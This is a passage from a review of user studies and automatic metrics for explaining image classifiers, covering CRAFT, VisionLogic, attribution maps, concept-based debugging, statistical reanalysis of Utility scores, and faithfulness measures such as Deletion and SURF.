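Colin and colleagues knew of this result and wanted to see whether it would hold in their own design. They chose kit foxes and red foxes because a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet confused the two often enough that half of the images shown could be ones it had misclassified. The 241 participants who passed the screening learned that the model made mistakes, but not which of its answers were wrong.

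The table gives the accuracy of the baseline group and the six attribution groups, along with the concept groups that Fel and colleagues added.

| Explanation | After 5 images | After 10 images | After 15 images | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% | 59.9% | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | 61.7% | 60.2% | 58.2% | 60.0% | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.4% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.7% | 0.98 |
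| Gradient × Input | 50.0% | 57.6% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 50.3% | 55.0% | 61.4% | 55.6% | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 51.0% | 60.2% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.4% | 52.5% | 54.1% | 53.7% | 0.90 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 55.5% | 49.5% | 53.3% | 52.8% | 0.88 |
| Full CRAFT | 56.5% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 52.2% | 0.87 |
| ACE | 48.4% | 46.5% | 46.1% | 47.0% | 0.78 |

No attribution method beat the baseline, and the eight original groups, including the control group, did not differ significantly. A comparison of groups this size would probably not detect a gain of less than about 8 points, so a small benefit remains possible. But every attribution method except plain gradient scored below the baseline, so an undetected benefit is unlikely for most of them.

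In the scenario devoted to failures, all three concept displays scored lower than every attribution method, and ACE fell slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Fel and colleagues had introduced CRAFT with an example of a model's error, an astronaut misclassified as a shovel, but they write that no method appears to exceed the baseline in this scenario and that more work is needed.

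### When the important regions look alike

Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution failed on the foxes because the regions that matter look much the same in both classes. If a map highlights the ears of both a kit fox and a red fox, a participant learns that ears matter but not which property of them does, such as their length, width or tip shape. With huskies and wolves, the highlighted regions show grass or snow, which are easy to tell apart.

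To test this idea, they took the patches that each attribution method marked as most important in the two classes and measured how alike they looked. They used LPIPS, a distance between two image patches that approximates people's own judgements of visual difference, and turned it into a similarity score:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{LPIPS}(p_A, p_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are important patches from the two classes. A higher score means that they look more alike.

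| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

Higher similarity went with lower Utility. Across the 18 combinations of method and scenario, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.75. Colin and colleagues conclude that attribution maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, however faithful or simple they are.

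The results don't support a fixed limit of this kind. On the leaves, Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.411, higher than any score for the foxes, yet it significantly improved people's predictions. The 18 points are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only three pairs of classes. The correlation is only about −0.3 for the foxes. It is about −0.97 for the huskies, but the direction of causation there is unclear. Low similarity may be a sign that a map marks the right feature. A map that clearly marks the background will produce patches of snow and grass, which look different, while a scattered map will pick up bits of both animals.

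A harder problem for the hypothesis is that it predicts the wrong result for concepts. If people lacked only the "what", CRAFT should have supplied it. One possible explanation is that CRAFT shows its concepts as crops, and a layperson may see no difference between a group of kit fox ears and a group of red fox ears. This is plausible, but it changes the claim, because the problem would then be people's ability to see the difference, whatever the method. A better remedy might be a name such as "ears longer than the muzzle" or two crops side by side with the difference marked, neither of which ACE or CRAFT offers.

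### Errors that follow no visible rule

Perhaps the participants in the fox scenario had nothing to learn. In the husky scenario, the model also misclassified half of the images used, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a bias is a special case of understanding failures. But the husky mistakes had a single cause that was easy to see. Nobody has identified what caused the fox mistakes, and there may be dozens of causes, such as an odd pose, poor light, a summer coat or a shadow across the face. If so, a participant who saw 15 examples, only about half of them mistakes, would rarely have seen the same cause twice.

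A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a rule people can see determines a share *r* of the model's answers and that the rest look random to them. The best accuracy anyone could reach is then:

$$r + \frac{1-r}{2}$$

If *r* is 0.2, the limit is 60 per cent, which is almost exactly what people scored without explanations, so no explanation could have raised their accuracy much. The results without explanations fit this account, since accuracy was 58.8 per cent after both five and fifteen images. However, the groups with SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input started at chance and finished slightly above the baseline. This could be noise, or there may have been something to learn and three sessions were too short.

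Another possibility is that the model follows a consistent rule that people can't recognise. To address this, Fel trained models to imitate human explanations, which also made the models more accurate. HIVE offers some evidence that models and people can judge similarity very differently. When participants rated how similar an image region was to one of ProtoTree's prototypes, their ratings had almost no relationship to the model's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the fox scenario with a model trained to use human strategies and checking whether its mistakes are easier to predict.

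Explanations may also be less reliable when the model is wrong, as Shen and Huang suggest. All these accounts fit the fox results about equally well, because the experiment did not vary the proposed causes separately. The missing rule seems the most likely cause because it explains why people learned so little even without explanations and why heatmaps and concepts both failed. The similarity hypothesis needs an extra assumption to explain why concepts failed.

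### Finding and repairing the cause

Many claims that concepts help people diagnose errors rest on demonstrations. In *Show and Tell* (2025), a model mistakes a traffic light for a parking meter. Querying the region with the lights shows that the model mostly detected signs there, and the researchers correct the answer by strengthening "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region. The example makes the method easy to understand, but the researchers had built the model and already knew the right answer.

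A test described as "human intervention" may not involve a human. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that works from a written caption of each image. For the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, the researchers automatically added the top concept of the true class to each caption, and accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points. This shows that the model responds to its concepts, but someone investigating a failure would have to work out which concept was missing.

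In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) worked with real users on datasets with known spurious correlations, such as Waterbirds, where the background tends to indicate the type of bird. Six users looked at the concepts of PIP-Net (displayed as image patches) and Post-hoc CBM (displayed as words) and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the task. The researchers then repaired the models and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and background with the most errors.

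| Worst-group accuracy | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing the marked concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra think this is because Post-hoc CBM has only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied on the background ones instead of the useful ones. After ordinary retraining, it used new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", in place of the removed ones.

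Their own method, CBDebug, uses the marked concepts to change the training data. It scores every training image for those concepts, then trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that image *i* comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight:

$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}$$

CBDebug gives a low weight to images of waterbirds on beaches, which are typical of the biased data, and a high weight to images of waterbirds on grass. It also mixes unwanted backgrounds into the typical images so that the background no longer predicts the class.

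These repairs are real and began with people's judgements from concept explanations, but the users' part was small. The researchers had told them to look for spurious concepts, and deciding that "beach" is not part of a bird takes little insight into the model. When a language model marked the concepts instead, worst-group accuracy for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds was 58.3 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for the human users, although both results varied widely between runs. The study had no comparison groups working from heatmaps or without explanations, so it doesn't show that concepts led people to a cause they would otherwise have missed.

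### Building a test from errors with a known cause

The fox scenario doesn't show why people failed, because nobody knows why the model failed. A better test would start from errors that researchers can explain. Researchers can produce such errors by planting a bias, but knowing how a dataset was built isn't enough to explain a model's errors on it. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method that groups a model's errors by the concepts it got wrong, traces two groups of errors on Waterbirds mainly to concepts about the bird's size. The background may have misled the model about size, or size may be a separate problem.

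Researchers need to confirm what caused the model's error on each test image. A feature of the image caused the error if changing only that feature makes the answer correct. For example, if a model calls a husky in snow a wolf but answers correctly when the snow is replaced with grass, the snow caused the error. Researchers should also make a change of similar size that ought not to matter, because the model's answer may flip after any change if the image is on the borderline between two classes.

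Concept bottleneck models make such checks easier because one can correct a concept directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial benchmarks for these models, defines the benefit of a correction as:

$$\Delta = P\big(h(t(g(x))) = y\big) - P\big(h(g(x)) = y\big)$$

The first part of the model, *g*, detects the concepts, *t* corrects some of them, *h* produces the answer, and *y* is the true class. If correcting "striped chest" fixes the answer, the fault was in detecting the stripes. If all the concepts are right and the answer is still wrong, the fault is in how the model combines them. CB-SLICE found groups of errors with both kinds of fault. A benchmark should include both, since a heatmap might show that the model missed a stripe but could hardly show that it gives stripes too little weight.

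Researchers should tell one group of participants the cause in plain words. If this group can't predict the model's answers better than the baseline group, the task is unsuitable for testing explanations. If it can, its score shows how much room there was for improvement. For example, if accuracy is 60 per cent in the baseline group and 90 per cent in the group told the cause, an explanation that raises accuracy to 75 per cent delivers half of the possible gain. This check needs only one extra group, and it can show whether the errors follow a rule that people can use.

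Known causes would also let researchers test the similarity hypothesis directly. They could edit one set of fox photographs so that only the background reliably predicts the class, and another so that only the ears do, then train a classifier on each. Each classifier would follow a single rule, but the important regions would look different for the background classifier and alike for the ear classifier. If similarity is why attribution fails, heatmaps should help people understand the background classifier but not the ear classifier. Also testing concepts shown as crops and concepts with names would show whether people need a picture or a word to recognize the ear rule.

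For each new image, participants should separately predict whether the model will be wrong, which label it will give, and what change to the image would correct it. The label options should be the classes the model ranks highest, as in HIVE, so that participants can't find the answer by common sense alone. Some of the images should be ones the model misclassifies for reasons that researchers didn't plant. Researchers will fail to find a cause for many of these errors and should report how many, because an explanation that works only on errors with a single clear cause may be of little help with the rest.

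## Analysing the scores and repeating the study

On the leaves, people who studied CRAFT explanations predicted the classifier's answers 1.3 points more accurately than people who studied plain gradient explanations. Whether a difference like this is meaningful depends on how much the scores of two groups of about 30 people would differ if both had studied identical explanations.

### How far apart two equal methods can land

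Each participant answers 21 scored questions, so a group of 30 gives 630 answers. Suppose every answer is right with probability 0.85, about the level people reached on the leaves with CRAFT or the plain gradient. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a group's average, is then:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{630}} \approx 0.014$$

That is 1.4 percentage points for one group and 1.4 × √2, or about 2.0 points, for the difference between two groups, so chance could easily have produced CRAFT's lead. The 2.0 figure is a rough estimate, not a published result, and it is a lower bound because it includes only random variation in individual answers. People also differ in skill and attention, and one group may by chance include more of the able participants.

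The tests that Colin and colleagues published allow a better estimate. They used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation between group averages by the variation within groups to give a statistic called *F*. Because they also published the averages, one can solve for the standard deviation *s* of people's scores within a group:

$$s^2 = \frac{n}{F\,(k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2$$

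Here *k* is the number of groups (eight), *n* is the number of people in each (about 30), $\bar{x}_i$ is the average of group *i*, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all groups. With the published *F* values of 9.19, 4.29 and 1.26, the results in percentage points are:

| Scenario | Spread from question luck alone | Spread implied by *F* | Standard error of a difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
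| Huskies and wolves | 10.1 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Leaves | 8.5 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Foxes | 10.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |

On the leaves, CRAFT's lead is about half a standard error. A study would need more than 800 people per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference that small. With the huskies, CRAFT was 12 points ahead of Grad-CAM, more than three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

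The fox scores varied little more than they would have from luck on the questions alone. If some participants had worked out the model's rule, they would have scored well above the rest and widened the spread, as seems to have happened with the huskies. Few participants, if any, can therefore have found a rule they could use. This supports the suspicion that the fox errors follow no visible rule.

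The same distinction helps with planning a study. If *p* is the average accuracy, *m* the number of questions and τ the standard deviation of people's underlying ability, then:

$$s^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{m} + \tau^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)$$

More questions shrink the first term but not the second. For the leaves, where most of the spread comes from luck on the questions, longer tests would help almost as much as more people. For the huskies, recruiting more people would help more than adding questions. Neither change makes up for a small set of test images. If everyone judges the same 21 photographs, even a thousand participants can't show whether the result holds for other photographs.

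Utility has a larger relative error than either accuracy because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If *a* is the accuracy with explanations and *b* the accuracy without them, the standard error (SE) of the ratio *U* is approximately:

$$\mathrm{SE}(U) \approx U\sqrt{\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(a)}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(b)}{b}\right)^2}$$

For Grad-CAM with the huskies, this gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.20 to 1.48 around the reported 1.34. All methods in a scenario share the same baseline, so an unusually weak baseline group raises all their Utility scores. To compare two methods, researchers should subtract one's accuracy from the other's and leave the baseline out.

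### Little room above the baseline

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, introduced an explanation method called VisionLogic. In the paper's version of September 2026, they test it with a repeat of the benchmark. In one scenario the classifier separated otters from beavers, and people without explanations already predicted about 89 per cent of its answers. Since nobody can score above 100 per cent, the highest possible Utility was:

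$$U_{\max} = \frac{1}{b} = \frac{1}{0.89} \approx 1.12$$

A ceiling effect makes a study less sensitive because baseline accuracy is so high that no explanation can raise it much. VisionLogic scored 1.10, but a much better explanation would have scored almost the same, because its 18 participants already gave 371 correct answers out of 378. The published average and spread imply that 13 of them made no mistakes.

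In the original husky scenario, the baseline of 61.6 per cent allowed a Utility of up to 1.62. A score of 1.10 therefore means something different in the two tests, and averaging Utility across scenarios gives the most weight to those with a low baseline. One can instead report the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). This is about 54 per cent for Grad-CAM with the huskies and over 80 per cent for VisionLogic with the otters. The second figure is uncertain because the otter baseline has a standard error of 3.6 points and is only 11 points below a perfect score.

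The better solution is to run the baseline group first, as a pilot study. If people predict more than about 80 per cent of the answers without help, the researchers should choose harder images before they spend money on the other groups.

### Averages or ranks

ANOVA works best when the scores in each group roughly follow a normal distribution and the groups have similar variances. A significant result means only that at least one group differs from another, so Colin and colleagues followed the ANOVA with Tukey's test, which compares the groups in pairs.

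Geng and colleagues object that earlier studies did not check these conditions. In their own data, scores in 11 of 15 groups failed a test of normality, and the variance also differed between the otter groups. High scores cluster just below 100 per cent, and this ceiling effect distorts the statistics as well as hiding improvements.

They therefore used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which replaces scores with ranks. It lines up all *N* participants in a scenario from lowest to highest accuracy and compares the average rank $\bar{r}_i$ of each group with the overall average:

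$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)} \sum_i n_i \left(\bar{r}_i - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

A large *H* means that some groups rank higher than others. With 21 questions, only 22 different scores are possible, so many people tie and the formula needs a correction. The groups differed significantly for the huskies (p = 0.00003) and the otters (p = 0.009), but not for the foxes (p = 0.058). Dunn's test, which also uses ranks, then compared the groups in pairs.

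Rank tests are safer when scores are close to the maximum, but they do not compare averages, and Utility is a ratio of averages. In the otter scenario, the CRAFT group and the group without explanations both averaged about 89 per cent, yet VisionLogic was significantly better than CRAFT (p = 0.031) and not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.156). Scores without explanations had a standard deviation of 16.8 points, compared with 11.1 for CRAFT, probably because many were nearly perfect and a few were very low. A few very low scores reduce an average much more than they reduce an average rank.

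A permutation test suits this benchmark better than either. The researcher shuffles the condition labels among the participants thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ in average accuracy by at least as much as the real ones. The test uses average accuracy, as Utility does, and doesn't require normally distributed scores. A rank test is still useful for checking whether a few extreme scores account for the result.

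### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Comparing every pair of groups takes ten tests with five groups and 28 with eight. If no explanation had any effect and the tests were independent, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40 per cent with ten tests and 76 per cent with 28. The tests aren't independent, because some pairs share a group, but the risk still grows with the number of tests.

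Geng and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. In the otter scenario, the uncorrected p-value for VisionLogic against no explanation is about 0.016, and multiplying it by ten gives 0.156. If the researchers had planned only the four comparisons with the baseline, the corrected value would have been 0.06. If they had planned only this one, they could have called the result significant at 0.016.

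Preregistration, which Sixt and colleagues used in their study of abstract animals, stops researchers from picking the most flattering of these answers after seeing the data. For a Utility study, the registered plan should specify one main comparison, the test, the images, the rules for excluding people and the number of participants. Researchers who keep recruiting until a difference becomes significant will produce too many false positives. Group sizes in the VisionLogic study range from 18 to 45. Screening alone can cause such differences, but readers can't be sure it did unless they know how many participants were planned for each group.

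### The borrowed baseline

The results table in the CRAFT paper has 11 rows per scenario, but Fel and colleagues collected new data for only three: ACE, CRAFT's concepts alone and full CRAFT. The baseline, the control and the six attribution methods come from the earlier study by Colin and colleagues, who had presented such reuse as an advantage of their design.

Fel and colleagues needed about 250 participants who passed the screening instead of the roughly 970 that all 11 conditions would have required, which saved about $1,200.

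The drawback is that nobody assigned participants at random between CRAFT and the baseline. Randomisation makes groups alike on average, even in ways that researchers haven't thought to measure. The CRAFT group took part at a different time from the baseline group and needed 5,000 completed tasks on Mechanical Turk, whereas the earlier study required 10,000 or the site's "Master" qualification. If experience helps, the lower requirement would put CRAFT at a disadvantage, but neither study measured the effect of experience. An ordinary significance test between the old and new groups would not correct for any such differences.

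Reusing a baseline also means reusing its sampling error. The husky baseline has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If it was too low by that much, every later method compared with it will look better than it is.

CRAFT's advantage over ACE doesn't depend on the old groups. In the husky scenario, the gap was 23.5 points, far too large to be due to chance. However, Fel's thesis has the same mismatch between this scenario's group sizes and the stated total, so a reader still can't tell whether eight people are missing from one group or the total is a misprint.

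A fresh baseline in all three scenarios would have cost about $150. Repeating one familiar method, such as Grad-CAM, is also worthwhile. If the baseline and the repeated method both reproduce their earlier scores, the researcher has good reason to use the other old results too. Otherwise, the old and new scores shouldn't be put in the same table.

### VisionLogic repeats the benchmark

Geng and colleagues collected new data for the baseline, control, ACE, CRAFT and VisionLogic groups. They recruited 531 people on Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and 465 passed the screening.

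VisionLogic works on the last layer of a classifier, where each class score is a weighted sum of features. For each image, it adds features in order of their contribution until the predicted class has the highest score. The resulting list of features is short, and for ResNet-50 it often contains just one. For each class, the method also records how strongly a feature must respond to count as active.

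To find a feature in the image, VisionLogic draws boxes around the brightest parts of a Grad-CAM map for that feature, blurs their contents and checks whether the feature becomes inactive. If it doesn't, the method includes fainter parts of the map and tries again. Deactivating the feature this way is direct evidence that the boxed region affects it, although Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurring can introduce artefacts. The accepted boxes can also be large, and in a test on ResNet-50 they typically covered 46 per cent of the image. The search succeeded for 90 per cent of features, compared with 81 per cent for randomly placed boxes of similar area.

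The human study kept most of the original procedure. The leaf photographs were no longer available, so the study used otters and beavers instead. Geng and colleagues marked the concepts from all three methods with boxes to reduce differences in presentation.

The table shows the average accuracies and Utility scores. The 95 per cent intervals come from the published standard errors and the formula for SE(*U*), without correction for multiple comparisons.

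| | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | about 68% | about 89% | 85–86% |
| Accuracy with CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy with VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |
| Utility of CRAFT | 0.89 (0.76–1.02) | 1.00 (0.91–1.09) | 0.92 (0.85–0.99) |
| Utility of VisionLogic | 1.25 (1.08–1.42) | 1.10 (1.01–1.19) | 0.98 (0.92–1.04) |
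| Utility of CRAFT in the original study | 1.53 | not tested | 0.87 |

With the huskies, VisionLogic was significantly better than each of the other four conditions. With the otters, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but, after correction, not better than no explanation. With the foxes, no two groups differed significantly. CRAFT did not differ significantly from the baseline in any scenario. The study therefore provides good evidence that VisionLogic's boxes helped people in one scenario, but no support for CRAFT. It can't show whether concepts are more useful than attribution maps, because no group was meant to test an attribution method.

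### Why CRAFT's score fell

In the husky scenario, people using CRAFT predicted 94.5 per cent of the answers in the first study and 60.5 per cent in the second. The 34-point gap is more than eight times its likely standard error, so it must have a cause other than chance.

A difference between the participants is not a convincing explanation. People on Prolific may be more or less attentive than those on Mechanical Turk, and the screening removed only 12 per cent of them, compared with more than a third in the original study. But if the new participants had been much worse at the task, the husky baseline should have fallen below the original 62 per cent, and it was slightly higher, at about 68 per cent.

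The display is a more likely explanation. A box shows where a concept is but, unlike CRAFT's usual crops, leaves the viewer to work out what the concept is. VisionLogic already uses boxes, so showing every method's concepts this way changed the other methods' explanations more than VisionLogic's. In the original study, CRAFT's crops alone gave a Utility of 1.38, so removing them could lower its score considerably.

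The classifier and images may matter just as much. Geng and colleagues don't specify which husky classifier their participants had to predict. If it used the animals' faces instead of the snow, the two studies tested CRAFT on different problems with the same name. VisionLogic's score shows that participants could learn something about how the classifier made its decisions, but not that it used the snow.

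For the foxes, the change in the baseline is more revealing than any change in CRAFT. Without explanations, people predicted 60 per cent of the answers in the first study and about 86 per cent in the second. Geng and colleagues don't report whether they kept the original even balance of right and wrong answers. Suppose the model is right on a share *c* of the images, and a participant ignores it and names the true animal correctly with probability *t*. The participant's accuracy at predicting the model is then:

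$$ct + (1-c)(1-t)$$

If *c* is 0.5, this is 50 per cent however well the participant knows foxes. If *c* is 0.95 and *t* is 0.9, it is 86 per cent. An unbalanced set of images would explain the new baseline even if no one had learned how the model works. It would also mean the scenario contained few failures to analyse.

The training procedure is another possible explanation. Geng and colleagues describe sessions with 5, 10 and 15 training images, and their participants could look back at all the training examples. The original study had five images in each session. Extra examples should help people who see no explanations, but they should have helped with the huskies too, and there the baseline rose by only about 6 points, compared with about 26 for the foxes. A difference in the images or the classifier fits this pattern better.

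The control condition is also unclear. Geng and colleagues call it a bottom-up saliency map, as in the original study, but cite the paper by Simonyan and colleagues that introduced the gradient map, an attribution method. The citation may be a mistake, but if they used gradient maps, the study had no uninformative control. The instructions also told people who saw no explanation that they were in the control group. Knowing this might have made them try less hard, which would raise every method's Utility. Neither problem affects the comparison between VisionLogic and CRAFT.

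Both papers found that the researchers' own method was best. All four researchers behind the original benchmark also worked on CRAFT, and the VisionLogic team chose a display that matches VisionLogic's output. None of this implies dishonesty. People know how to get the best from a method they invented and notice when its display is confusing, but they have less reason to improve a competitor's method.

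The most likely reasons for the fall in CRAFT's score are the change of display and a change in the classifier or images, but the studies can't separate their effects because both may have changed at once. CRAFT's original husky result is probably sound for the classifier and display that Fel and colleagues used, but it isn't evidence that CRAFT's concepts will help with another classifier or in another format.

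A small experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could take the original husky classifier and photographs and randomly assign new participants to four groups: no explanation, CRAFT in its original display, CRAFT with boxes, and VisionLogic with boxes. If only the original display helped, the cause would be the format. If both versions of CRAFT helped, the classifier or images would be the more likely cause. Thirty people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points, and at the original estimate the study would cost about $200. Ideally, an independent group would run it after both teams had approved the displays.

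### A reporting checklist

Much of the conflict would be easier to resolve if the papers had included a few more details. A study of usefulness should report:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The classifier, its training data and its accuracy on ordinary images | To check whether two studies explain the same behaviour |
| How often the classifier is right on the images shown, and how often it gives each answer | To work out how well people could do without learning its rule |
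| All images, and a screenshot of every condition | To repeat the study and see what a common format removed |
| How the control picture is calculated | To confirm that it contains no information about the model |
| The recruitment service, entry requirements, dates, payment and instructions | To judge whether participants in different studies are comparable |
| How many people in each group started, failed each check and finished | To spot uneven exclusions and totals that don't add up |
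| How people were assigned, and which groups come from an earlier study | To know which comparisons are randomised |
| Each group's size, average accuracy and standard deviation, with anonymous individual answers | To calculate uncertainty and try other tests |
| Utility with a confidence interval and the highest value the baseline allows | To recognise noise and ceiling effects |
| The registered plan, including the main comparison and target sample size, and any later changes | To tell planned tests from those chosen afterwards |
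| The statistical test, the number of comparisons and all p-values before and after correction | To see how far the conclusion depends on the correction |
| Who developed each method and who designed its display | To judge whether competing methods received equal care |

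## Replacing participants with metrics or simulated users

Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method in one scenario costs only $50, but a developer who changes a method every day still can't recruit 30 people each time. An automatic metric avoids recruitment by scoring the explanation itself. A simulated user, usually a language model, replaces the participant in a prediction study. Either can replace people if it leads to the same choice of method as a study with people would.

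### Deleting the important pixels

The usual faithfulness metric for attribution maps is Deletion. A program removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, usually by replacing them with a fixed value. It runs the classifier after each step and averages the class probability over all steps:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T} p_c\big(x^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after *t* removals and $p_c$ is the probability of the class that the map explains. In an invented example, one map makes the probability fall from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so its Deletion score is 0.26. Another map makes it fall from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so its score is 0.48. The first map is better because removing the pixels it marked lowered the probability faster.

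The score depends on the value that replaces the removed pixels. Colin and colleagues note that an attribution method has an advantage if it uses the same value internally, as occlusion would if both it and the test painted pixels grey. The classifier may also lose confidence just because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike its training data. A variant called ROAR rules this out by retraining the classifier after each removal, but it then tests new classifiers instead of the one that needs explaining.

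Colin and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their six attribution methods in all three scenarios as 1 − Deletion, where higher means more faithful, and compared it with Utility. Faithfulness did not explain why the maps failed on the foxes. With the huskies and the leaves, the least useful methods had some of the best faithfulness scores. The researchers describe the relationship as weak and possibly inverse, and warn that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

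The warning is stronger than the data support. Each scenario includes only six methods, so a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant, and the Utility scores are also uncertain by several points. But the results are a good reason not to choose an attribution method for its Deletion score. A map of scattered specks can mark many influential pixels without showing a person any pattern.

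If unreadable maps are the problem, simpler maps should be more useful. Colin and colleagues estimated a map's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it, from the map's file size after JPEG compression, because the exact value can't be computed. A smooth blob compresses to a smaller file than a field of specks. Smaller files went with higher Utility for the huskies, but the leaves gave no clear result, and no method was useful on the foxes. The husky result fits the earlier finding that coarse maps suit a large feature such as snow. File size can't be a general substitute for participants, though, because a useless blank map would have the smallest file.

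### Rebuilding the answer from the concepts

Researchers also test concepts by deleting them, but their methods differ. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them with plausible content, HU-MCD masks them, and CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero and rebuilds the activations. Kumar and Ahuja object to all of these methods in the CVPR paper *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. Setting a coefficient to zero may not remove the concept completely, or may disturb other concepts. It can also create activations that no real image produces, on which the network may behave unpredictably.

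They prefer to ask whether the explanation alone is enough to work out the model's output. This requires a surrogate, a formula that turns the explanation into class scores. Kumar and Ahuja argue that it should be as simple as the calculation a reader could do mentally, use every part of the explanation, and count errors on all classes. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results, much like the explanation of "golf course" that Ramaswamy and colleagues gave their participants:

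$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}(x)$$

Here $z_{i,k}(x)$ is the amount of class *i*'s concept *k* in the image, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance. SURF converts these scores into probabilities $\hat{p}_i$ and compares them with the model's probabilities $p_i$, averaging over a set of images *V*:

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2|V|}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_i |p_i(x) - \hat{p}_i(x)|$$

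An error of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and an error of 1 means they don't overlap. A second score averages the errors in the raw class scores.

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose relative quality they already knew. The perfect one used the weights of the classifier's last layer as its concepts. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a worse score after each change. The comparison included two earlier measures, ICE-Eval and C-SHAP-Eval, which rebuild the network's activations and run its last layer on them. The table shows how often each surrogate's prediction matched the classifier's.

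| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Random concepts and importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, error in probabilities | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

C-SHAP-Eval scored random concepts far above perfect ones. Its surrogate contains a small network with a million trainable parameters, which can presumably learn the classes from random input, though this doesn't explain why it failed with the perfect explanation. A version trained with a different loss scored about 6 per cent in every condition. ICE-Eval detected the random concepts but not the random importance scores, because its surrogate doesn't use them. SURF's perfect score in the first column is expected because its formula is the same weighted sum that the last layer computes. The rise in its error at each step is more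 useful evidence, although the last increase was small.

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven concept methods on a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into the classes of the Caltech-101 dataset, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Surrogate gives the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
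| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active features at a time, has the lowest error here. Four methods that look equally good in the last column differ widely in the middle one. Grobrügge and colleagues had earlier used a deletion test to argue that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD. SURF gives the same ranking when the methods find few concepts, but ranks MCD higher when they find more.

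CRAFT's error of 0.878 is almost the same as that of a completely random explanation of the same network. Yet people who studied CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 94.5 per cent of the husky classifier's answers. The experiments used different classifiers and numbers of concepts, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much the two standards differ. Participants in the husky study only had to predict which of two classes the classifier would choose, whereas SURF requires the right probability for every class.

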